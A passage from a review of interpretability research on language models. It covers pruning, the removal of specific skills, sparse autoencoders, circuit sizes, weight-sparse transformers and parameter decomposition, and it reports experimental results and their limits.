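A possible reply is that a bigger network gives training more subnetworks to choose from, and so a better chance of finding a simple one that works. This is the idea behind the lottery ticket hypothesis. If it is right, the removable share of weights should grow with model size, and larger models do generally lose less performance at the same sparsity. The opposing view predicts the same pattern, because models in one family often train on similar amounts of text, so the larger ones see fewer tokens per weight and should have more unused capacity. Comparing models of different sizes at the same number of tokens per weight would help separate the two explanations.

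Others reply that the structure is simple but spread over many weights, so deleting single weights damages everything at once. If so, changing the coordinates before pruning should help. SliceGPT does this, and even then no large part of a model appears unused. The parts could still be separable, because splitting a model into parts need not make it smaller. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the matrices of a 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 pieces, each a column vector times a row vector, with about 10,000 in use. Storing one piece takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so storing 10,000 takes 15 to 38 million, while the original matrices hold about 28 million weights (arithmetic).

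How much a model can be pruned also depends on what it has learned. Rules of grammar and arithmetic are short, but history and biology consist largely of details that can't be derived from rules. A model could use only a few simple procedures and still be hard to prune because it also stores an enormous number of facts. The evidence is mixed on whether moderate pruning removes facts and leaves procedures, as this would imply, since pruned models can lose the ability to do long calculations before they lose factual recall.

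### Removing one skill and keeping another

Removing a specific skill tests separability more directly than overall pruning does. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) began with small networks and an artificial task. The input is a string of six control bits, which specify the problem, and 18 task bits, which supply the data. Each control bit corresponds to three of the task bits, and when it is on, the network must determine whether those three contain an odd number of ones. When several control bits are on, the count covers all their task bits together.

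Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of problems, each with three single problems and their combination. They then tried to keep one family's combined problem and remove the other's:

1. Switch off each neuron in turn and measure how much the loss on the wanted problem changes.
2. Delete the neurons that change it least.
3. Train briefly on the wanted problem, for too few steps to learn it from scratch.

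Without the last step, accuracy fell quickly as neurons were removed. With it, the wanted skill came back at higher sparsity, but the unwanted skill could often be partly recovered too. The outcome depended heavily on the random seed. Although the task was the same, the two skills were separate enough in some networks for pruning to remove one permanently, but entangled in others. Separability therefore depended partly on chance during training, so failing to remove a skill from one network is weak evidence that the skill could not have had its own neurons.

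A penalty called the group lasso made the skills easier to separate. If $g$ is the group of weights that belong to one neuron, the penalty is

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

The group lasso penalty adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, so it is lower when the same total squared weight is concentrated in fewer neurons. Two neurons with lengths 3 and 4 give a penalty of 7, while lengths 5 and 0 give 5. Ordinary weight decay gives 25 in both cases. After 10,000 training steps with the group lasso penalty, the network tolerated more pruning, and the unwanted skill did not return at any sparsity. But those steps trained only the wanted skill, so the penalty changed the network rather than simply revealing an existing separation.

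The same study shows why some skills may be hard to separate in principle. Networks trained on four single problems along with their combination learned the combination in 27 of 40 runs, while networks trained only on the combination never learned it, even after 2 billion examples. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer solves the single problems and the second combines the answers. If so, removing the network's ability to solve one of the single problems would also break the combination, even though the network has a clear structure.

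Michaud and colleagues also pruned MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, aiming to keep its ability to predict Python code. The loss rose quickly, but further training on Python brought it down. After moderate retraining, deleting random neurons worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores. This suggests that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that the scores can find. However, retraining also hides differences between pruning methods when the skill to be kept is general text prediction. They did not measure what the pruned model lost outside Python, and they say that a better pruning strategy might separate skills more cleanly.

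Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, found stronger signs of specialisation in Qwen2.5 models built for maths or code. They cite Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), who used selective neuron pruning to weaken particular skills. Siam and colleagues compared each neuron's average activity on target prompts, such as maths problems, with its activity on reading questions and small talk:

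$$S_n=\frac{\mu_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the neuron's activity over all the prompts. They removed the lowest-scoring neurons from every MLP, then fine-tuned the models on the target task. The table gives the accuracy of the two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K (maths) and HumanEval (programming problems).

| Neurons removed | Maths | Maths, fine-tuned | Code | Code, fine-tuned |
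|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5% | – | 85.4% | – |
| 5% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| 15% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 74.4% | 82.9% |
| 25% | 82.9% | 86.1% | 59.8% | 78.1% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 73.8% | 43.3% | 68.3% |

Siam and colleagues report that accuracy falls more steeply once more than 15–20% of neurons are removed, but their results don't show one threshold for all the models. The 7-billion-parameter maths model has its largest drop between 25% and 30%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter code model's accuracy falls from 62.8% to 47.6% when the first 5% of neurons are removed. Problems with ending an answer appear sooner than the loss of accuracy. With 20% of its neurons removed, the larger maths model failed to stop properly or fell into a loop on 28% of problems, sometimes after giving the right answer, and at 30% it did so on nearly all of them.

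Removing the roughly 10% of neurons most specific to the target task made performance collapse completely, whereas the maths model still scored 92.2% without its 10% least specific neurons. Random removal also did more harm than removing the least specific neurons. So neurons clearly differ in how much maths depends on them. But maths must share neurons with other text, because otherwise removing the third most associated with other text would have lowered the score by far less than 37 points.

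The collapse alone also doesn't show whether the critical neurons serve only maths, because a model that can no longer write any text will fail at maths too. A better test tracks two skills, such as predicting code and predicting ordinary text, as neurons are removed, and compares targeted with random removal. If targeted removal harms code much more than text, while random removal harms both about equally, the two skills are at least partly separable.

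### Parts that are not neurons

These experiments can find only skills that line up with neurons. A sparse autoencoder looks for other units. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a long list:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU. Training minimises

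$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activations while keeping most features at zero. Each feature corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction in the model's activation space. In the toy model that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, a sparse autoencoder with five features could in principle recover all five directions. Deleting either coordinate would damage several features at once.

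An autoencoder is trained to produce sparse descriptions, so it would find one for almost any activations. To show that the model uses the features, researchers have to change them and see what happens. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) grouped features that were active together on a handful of prompts. Some groups represented concepts, such as a country, and others represented relations, such as "capital city of". Switching off a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways. This is evidence for separable parts that neuron pruning can't isolate, although recalling a capital city is a much narrower ability than writing code.

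### How many components one prediction needs

If each prediction needs few parts, a model could be hard to prune only because different predictions need different ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using a grammar task. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". If $m$ is the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ is

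$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

To measure $m(C)$, they fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average activity, and to measure $m(\varnothing)$, they did the same to all the neurons. A circuit of about 200 neurons had a faithfulness close to 1, and fixing just those 200 removed nearly all of the preference. The model has a calculated total of about 459,000 MLP neurons.

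Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the MLPs' outputs, and about as small as circuits built from autoencoder features. But the task was narrow, since the circuit only had to choose between two forms of one verb. The attention heads also kept working, and neurons outside the circuit still contributed their average values.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, asked how many components it takes to produce one token out of the whole vocabulary. The main model has the same layout as GPT-2 small and 46,080 components, each either an MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head. Every component adds its activity $a_u$ times a fixed vector $c_u$ to the residual stream. With $r$ as the direction that raises the predicted token's score, its direct contribution is

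$$\kappa_u=a_u\,(c_u\cdot r)$$

and the contributions of all the components add up to a total $N$. The next table gives medians over predictions to which the model assigned a probability of at least 30%.

| What Oskin counted | Components |
|---|---|
| Strongest contributors that add up to 90% of $N$ | 53 |
| The same, treating negative contributions as positive | 23,971 |
| Strongest contributors whose removal changes the prediction | 13 |
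| A set that produces the token with everything else at that position off | 8 |

The 53 components account for 90% of the net total $N$ but only about 4% of the positive contributions. Negative contributions add up to about 20 times $N$, so positive ones must add up to about 21 times $N$, and 0.9 divided by 21 is about 4%. The 53 components reach 90% of $N$ because the remaining positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. When Oskin kept only such a set (57 components on average) and switched off the rest at that position, the predicted token's lead over the next-highest-scoring token still shrank by 10.8 points on the model's scoring scale. It shrank by 36.2 points with a random set of the same size.

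The switching-off experiments are better evidence. Removing 13 random components rarely changes a prediction. In 115 predictions, eight random components never produced the right token, and the eight strongest contributors did so only 7% of the time. Oskin found sets of eight that did produce it, using a search that was given the right token and added or removed components until the model predicted it. The 115 predictions exclude those where the search failed and those where the current token's embedding alone gave the right token. The whole model was still running at every other position in the text, so the eight components could use information computed by thousands of others.

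There is also no single correct set of components. Searches from two starting points found sets that shared about a third of their combined members, and a fifth of the pairs had no members in common. When Oskin removed strong contributors, the token's score fell by only about half the expected amount because other components compensated. A small set can therefore be enough to produce a prediction even if the full model produces it differently.

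These results are still compatible with the failure of pruning. Across 1.5 million predictions, 86% of components appeared at least once among the contributors that make up 90% of $N$. Each prediction relies directly on a few dozen components, but predicting the whole text uses most of the model, as in the imaginary model of 1,000 programs. Activation sparsity fits this pattern, since models can skip most neurons on each token but can't lose most of them permanently.

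The counts grow when they include the components that feed the direct contributors. Oskin traced these components back through the layers of models with up to 7 billion parameters and reached 1–3% of the model. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, that share would be about 6,000 to 18,000 components for one token, far too many for a person to read through.

The components are harder to interpret than to count. Oskin could name what 48% of them write, usually a grammatical group such as first names or units of measurement. The names had some predictive value, because the share of a prediction credited to a component correlated at 0.60 with how much deleting it hurt the model. It was harder to name what activates a component. Only about a quarter of the input that drives an MLP neuron came from recognisable groups of tokens, and the rest came from concepts with no counterpart in the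 vocabulary. A poor model can also have a small circuit. In the worst of eight training runs, which ended with a perplexity of 39.5 instead of about 19, a single component made up 90% of a prediction.

### Are pruned models easier to understand?

Pruning could still help if it left a simpler network. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang pruned it to 70% or 90% sparsity, retrained it, and compared the result with the original and with a dense copy retrained the same way.

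Pruning made the weights more modular. Zhang divided each MLP's neurons into groups and measured how much connection strength ran between groups, compared with a copy whose weights were shuffled. Pruning with Wanda raised the modularity score from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%. When the shuffled copy kept the zeros in place, the score at 70% was only 0.33, so most of the increase at that sparsity came from the pattern of zeros.

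Pruning and retraining did not make the computation simpler. For each of 100 kinds of image, such as alligators, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's yes-or-no decisions about that class, with all other nodes fixed at their averages. The original model needed 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes. Pruned and retrained models needed slightly more (0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more with Wanda), and the sets for different classes overlapped at least as much as before. These sets contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

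Retraining accounts for part of the change. Circuits in the retrained dense copy grew by 0.24 points, and circuits in the model pruned to 70% and retrained the same way grew by a further 0.58. Retraining also changed other measures of interpretability, such as how selectively single neurons respond to a class, about as much as pruning did. Without a retrained dense copy for comparison, researchers could easily attribute these effects to pruning.

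Zhang also checked that the model depended on the circuits. After pruning without retraining, restoring the deleted weights inside a class's circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring as many weights elsewhere. Using averages may make pruned models' circuits look larger, because averages disrupt these models more than the original. With activations from other images instead, the 90% sparse model's circuits were no longer clearly larger than the original's, but they weren't smaller either. Results may also differ between image classes and language tasks. Language models trained with most of their weights at zero have much smaller circuits than dense ones, so how a model becomes sparse seems to matter.

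For language models, the main evidence on pruned representations comes from sparse autoencoders. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) applied autoencoders trained on dense models to pruned versions of those models. They prove that the average squared error in a pruned matrix's output, which SparseGPT and Wanda try to keep low, limits how much worse the autoencoder can get at reproducing the activations. As this bound predicts, autoencoders degraded much less under Wanda and SparseGPT than under magnitude pruning. Pruning harmed them most in the middle layers. When an old autoencoder still works, the pruned model's activations resemble the original's, so pruning has preserved the old representation with some added error rather than produced a simpler one.

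Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained new autoencoders on the pruned models and looked for matching features. A feature counted as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Rarely active features survived much more often than common ones, as the table shows for models pruned with Wanda. The dense models have perplexities of 17.7 (Llama) and 64.2 (Gemma).

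| Pruned model | Perplexity | Rarest fifth surviving | Most common fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 30% | 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 50% | 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on more heavily shared weights than rare ones do. If that is right, pruning keeps specialised parts and destroys general ones. But nearly two thirds of the rarest features survived in a Gemma model that could no longer predict text, so survival in this sense does not mean that a feature still works. Surviving features also did not matter more to the dense model's output, since switching off one of the 100 best-matched features had about as much effect as switching off one of the 100 worst-matched.

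How the autoencoders were trained may explain part of the pattern. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random seeds, fewer than 4% of the features matched. They used one seed as the reference for comparing dense and pruned models, so both autoencoders probably started from the same random values. A rarely active feature gets few updates and may stay close to its starting direction. If so, it would match its counterpart regardless of what pruning did to the model. Repeating the comparison with different seeds would test this.

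An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well after pruning has badly damaged the model. One trained on the dense Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance in its activations unexplained. After Wanda pruned the model to 50% sparsity, raising its perplexity to 34,020, the same autoencoder left only 2.4% unexplained. A few very large activations may account for most of the variance, so an autoencoder could reproduce those well and still miss the smaller differences that the model needs to choose the next word.

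## Sparse training and parameter decomposition as ways to find circuits

Pruning a trained model doesn't seem to simplify its computation. Sparse training and parameter decomposition are two other ways to look for simple circuits. Sparse training holds most of the weights at zero while the model learns. Parameter decomposition leaves a trained dense model intact and expresses its weights as a sum of simple pieces, few of which matter for any one input. Both methods have produced circuits small enough for a person to follow, but a small circuit that gives the right answer may still work differently from the full model.

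### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. They aimed to produce circuits that a person could read, which is not the goal of studies of scaling laws for sparse training. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates of the residual stream, so sparse training favors keeping each concept in one place.

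Each training step has three parts:

1. Update all the weights with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.
2. In every matrix, keep the same share of weights, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.
3. Lower that share slightly, so that it falls from 100% at the start to its target about halfway through training.

In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The gradients stay dense, so a weight set to zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. The limit on nonzero weights also covers the embeddings and biases. A milder limit on activations keeps only the largest quarter of them in most places in the model. A separate dense table records which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to store these pairs. A typical model has eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions.

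Magnitude works better here than in one-shot pruning, because the other weights can adapt to every deletion.

### Finding the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a closing single or double quote. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one coordinate of the residual stream at the point where a block reads or writes it. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

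To find a task's circuit, they give every node a number $\tau_i$ and replace its activation $x_i$ with

$$\Theta(\tau_i)\,x_i+\big(1-\Theta(\tau_i)\big)\,\bar x_i$$

where $\Theta$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and $\bar x_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text. A node with a positive $\tau_i$ works normally, and any other node is stuck at its average, which is called mean ablation. The model's weights stay fixed while the numbers $\tau_i$ train on the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. The step function $\Theta$ has no useful slope, so training uses the slope of a smooth sigmoid in its place.

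The search returns the smallest circuit it can find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. The circuit must use the same nodes for every prompt and every position in the text. This is a stricter requirement than Oskin used, since Oskin looked for a separate set of components for each prediction.

### How one model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

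1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote. A second neuron is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones.
2. A head in a later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its value to the last position.
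4. A positive value there raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of a closing single quote.

Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across ordinary training text. Loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to things unrelated to quotes.

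A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If this account is right, the model should fail to detect nesting in long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The full, unpruned model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can also make the sparse model close a flat list twice. Predicting errors in the full model is stronger evidence for a circuit than reproducing the right answers with most of the model switched off.

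A third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and a researcher needed about a day to interpret each circuit.

### Circuit size, capability and compute

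At about the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's, on average across the tasks. In the reverse test, Gao and colleagues removed a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, and performance on the task fell severely.

Making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but raises the model's loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. A wider model has more possible positions for those weights, and the choice of positions can store information, as it does in a pruning mask. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, recording the positions takes up to 11.4 bits per non-zero weight, by calculation. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, which fits the idea that longer training stores more patterns in a network.

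Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Computations on scattered weights can't use a GPU's fastest units, which multiply dense matrices. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible units. Many neurons also stop activating on any input during training, which wastes computation. Gao and colleagues expect that even specialised hardware could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because every weight would need its own route across the chip.

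Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the size limit and the extra computation as unsolved problems. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones. They suggest training a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to learn which circuit patterns recur and might also appear in larger dense models.

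### Bridges to dense models

To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges. A bridge before each attention block and each MLP translates activations between the two models, in both directions. The training loss penalizes translation errors. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other.

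A researcher can then change one readable node in the sparse model and translate that change into the dense model. In a four-layer pair, shifting the sparse model's quote-type signal towards "single" and translating the change made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon also worked, but the effect was weaker.

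These tests show that the two models store some information in corresponding directions, but not that the dense model processes it through an equally small circuit. The sparse model learned to imitate the dense one, and it could reach matching activations by a different route.

### Small circuits that work differently from the model

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work in 2026 with models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

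The researcher then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task. After a phrase such as "when Rita went home," the right answer was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that solved this task with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The nonsensical task's larger circuit is somewhat reassuring, but the model had no reason to learn that task.

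Choosing nodes can create a behaviour because there are so many combinations. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than $10^{87}$ possible sets of 30, and the nonsense task requires only one set that separates five male names from five female ones.

Pruned circuits for sensible tasks also failed to match the full model in some ways. One head attended strongly to the name in the sentence in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit, which still worked because its value nodes responded almost only to names. Some nodes also changed roles. After pruning, one node signalled the gender of the first name and lowered the score of "him", although its activity at that position in the full model didn't depend on the first name.

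The clearest failure came on a task where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names in a sentence. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 89% of the time on such prompts and 81% when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. But many of the 77 pruning runs that met the target loss produced circuits that used only the shortcut, and these failed almost completely when both names had the same gender.

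### Cancelling parts and rescaled signals

A circuit can mislead in this way when the parts outside it cancel. Suppose three nodes add +1, +3 and −3 to the score of the right token, for a total of +1. Keeping only the first node leaves the score at +1, so that node looks sufficient. Removing it brings the score to 0, so it also looks necessary. But removing only the second node gives −2, and removing only the third gives +4. A circuit that leaves out the two strongest nodes would therefore pass both of the tests that Gao and colleagues used.

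Normalisation can also make the small part of a circuit that survives pruning look complete. Before the last step, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If the stream has length 100 and 10 of it points towards the right token, that token's share after rescaling is 0.1. If pruning shrinks the stream to length 10 and leaves 2 pointing towards the token, the share rises to 0.2, even though the part pointing towards the token has shrunk by four fifths. When the researcher held the scaling at its full-model values, circuits with the same loss became much larger. On the two-name task, fixing the scaling made the larger model's circuits generalise better but the smaller model's generalise worse, so it doesn't solve the whole problem.

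The researcher presents these results as evidence of a fault in the pruning algorithm, with little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. The replication also set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average values, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes.

Gao and colleagues had already called mean ablation an imperfect test. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on other text without hurting performance. They argue that setting activations to their averages should harm a circuit more often than help it. That is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but pruning searches for the rare combinations of ablations that help. Gao and colleagues also fit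 a new scale and offset to the pruned model's final scores, and say it is unclear whether this is sound in general.

The objection counts most against the 16-fold difference in size, which depends on automatic pruning. The string and bracket circuits have more support because the team changed individual nodes by hand and correctly predicted errors in the full model. No one has yet shown whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a pruning method that passes stricter tests.

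### Explaining single weights

Researchers can also test sparse models without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether a short description could predict where in ordinary text a single weight matters. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write about 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule picks out the words "import" and "from".

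To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then everywhere except where it doesn't. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight works only where rule $f$ applies, the rule's recovery is

$$1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply should give a recovery near zero. A weight counts as explained if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the rule covers no more than half of the text.

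The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, and the share that passed reliably across 10 new samples. Pythia-70M is an ordinary dense language model.

| Model | Original text | New samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 13.2% | 1.5% |
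| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models from the replication, because they share an architecture and training text. Nearly all the apparent successes in the dense models disappear on new samples. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

These results come from removing one weight at a time, so they avoid the main objection to pruned circuits, that pruning can choose combinations of weights whose effects cancel. They support the claim that sparse training makes individual weights more readable. But about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no rule that holds up. That share may fall with a richer language for the rules, which are mostly based on one token and its neighbours and can't easily express something like "inside an open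 string". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a rule describes where a weight matters, not what it computes there.

### Writing dense weights as a sum of pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for readable parts in a model that had no pressure to be sparse. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{T}+\Delta$$

Each piece $u_cv_c^T$ reads one input direction, $v_c$, and writes one output direction, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ should be small. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows it to separate features in superposition.

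*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents VPD, the third version of parameter decomposition. In the first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, every component had as many numbers as the whole network, so memory use grew quickly. The second, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, used pieces of single matrices as components and tested them by removing random combinations. Researchers applied these two methods mainly to toy models and, in one case, to a single layer of GPT-2 small. VPD adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combinations to remove.

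For every token, a separate network estimates how much the model needs each piece, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The training program then multiplies each piece by a mask value $m_c$ that can lie anywhere between $g_c$ and 1:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^{T},\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

A piece with $g_c=1$ must stay fully on, while one with $g_c=0$ can be on, off or anywhere in between. In simplified form, training solves

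$$\min_{u,v,g}\;\max_{g\le m\le 1}\;D\big(W,W'\big)+\beta\sum_c g_c^{\,q}$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two models' predictions (their KL divergence) and the last term penalises pieces for being needed. The adversary controls $m$ and tries to make the difference as large as possible. The full objective also includes the same difference under random masks, a penalty on the remainder, and a penalty on pieces that many tokens need. This last penalty discourages combining two unrelated functions in one piece.

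This rule closes the loophole for the three nodes that add +1, +3 and −3. Removing the +3 and −3 nodes together leaves the total unchanged, but the adversary can remove just one of them, which changes the total, so both must count as needed.

The adversary also rules out a decomposition that is just a lookup table. Suppose each training text had its own piece that produced the right output when every other piece was off. These pieces would match the model perfectly without showing how it works. But the adversary could also switch on the pieces for thousands of other texts, which would make the output wrong.

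### What the decomposition recovers

The Goodfire team applied VPD to a four-layer model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. An average token needs 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use, or 2.1%. The next table, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, gives the loss when different pieces are on. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

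| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with $g_c$ above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with $g_c$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the pieces reproduce the model almost exactly, so most of the error comes from switching off pieces that a token supposedly doesn't need. Keeping every piece with $g_c$ above zero adds 0.23 nats, about as much as deleting half of LLaMA-2-7B's weights with Wanda, though that model is far larger.

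The adversary finds much bigger errors, with predictions differing by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of its search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can therefore still destroy the output. The team thinks a better search during training could make the decomposition more robust. It doesn't aim for complete robustness because an adversary with enough freedom could add up tiny random effects from thousands of idle pieces, making every piece look necessary. How much robustness a faithful explanation needs is an open question.

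The number of pieces in use seems to depend on the model rather than on the settings. It stayed about the same when the number allowed ranged from half to four times the original. In transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a long list of sparse features, the number in use kept growing, as broad features split into narrower ones.

Many of the pieces in attention layers span several heads. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens, and removing the query piece weakens this attention in several heads. Deleting a whole head in this model would therefore remove part of several functions without fully removing any of them, which may be one reason why pruning by heads does so much damage.

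### Six pieces or 150

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also shows how much a circuit's size depends on the test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The paper looks for the pieces behind this prediction twice, first by switching off everything else and then with an adversary.

| Search method | Pieces kept | Probability with the rest off | Probability under the adversary |
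|---|---|---|---|
| Switch everything else off | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are easy to interpret. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and two capture the pattern that "lost" often comes before a pronoun. They still give the right answer when "lady" replaces "princess". But they predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, because switching off the rest removes support for other words. The full model has to outweigh those alternatives, which the six pieces can't do alone.

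The larger set is closer to what the model does, although the adversary can still lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. For "The prince lost his crown", the same search kept 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess circuit. For closing an angle bracket, it kept 158 pieces with the adversary and 14 without it. So even a four-layer model uses well over a hundred pieces to predict one simple token, and the team did not try to explain all of them.

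According to the paper, the same problem probably affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking. That would include the small neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and the sets of eight components that can produce a token in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Those counts show how few parts can produce an output when the others are held in one particular state. The number of parts that influence the output may be much larger.

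The Goodfire team also tested its understanding by editing the model. One piece responds to the first character of text emoticons such as ":)". The team changed the direction this piece writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked with limited side effects. A conventional fine-tuning method trained on 10 examples disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text more, but with 947 examples it beat the manual edit on every measure. The team picked emoticons because the model has several pieces devoted almost entirely to them, so other behaviours would probably be harder to edit this way.
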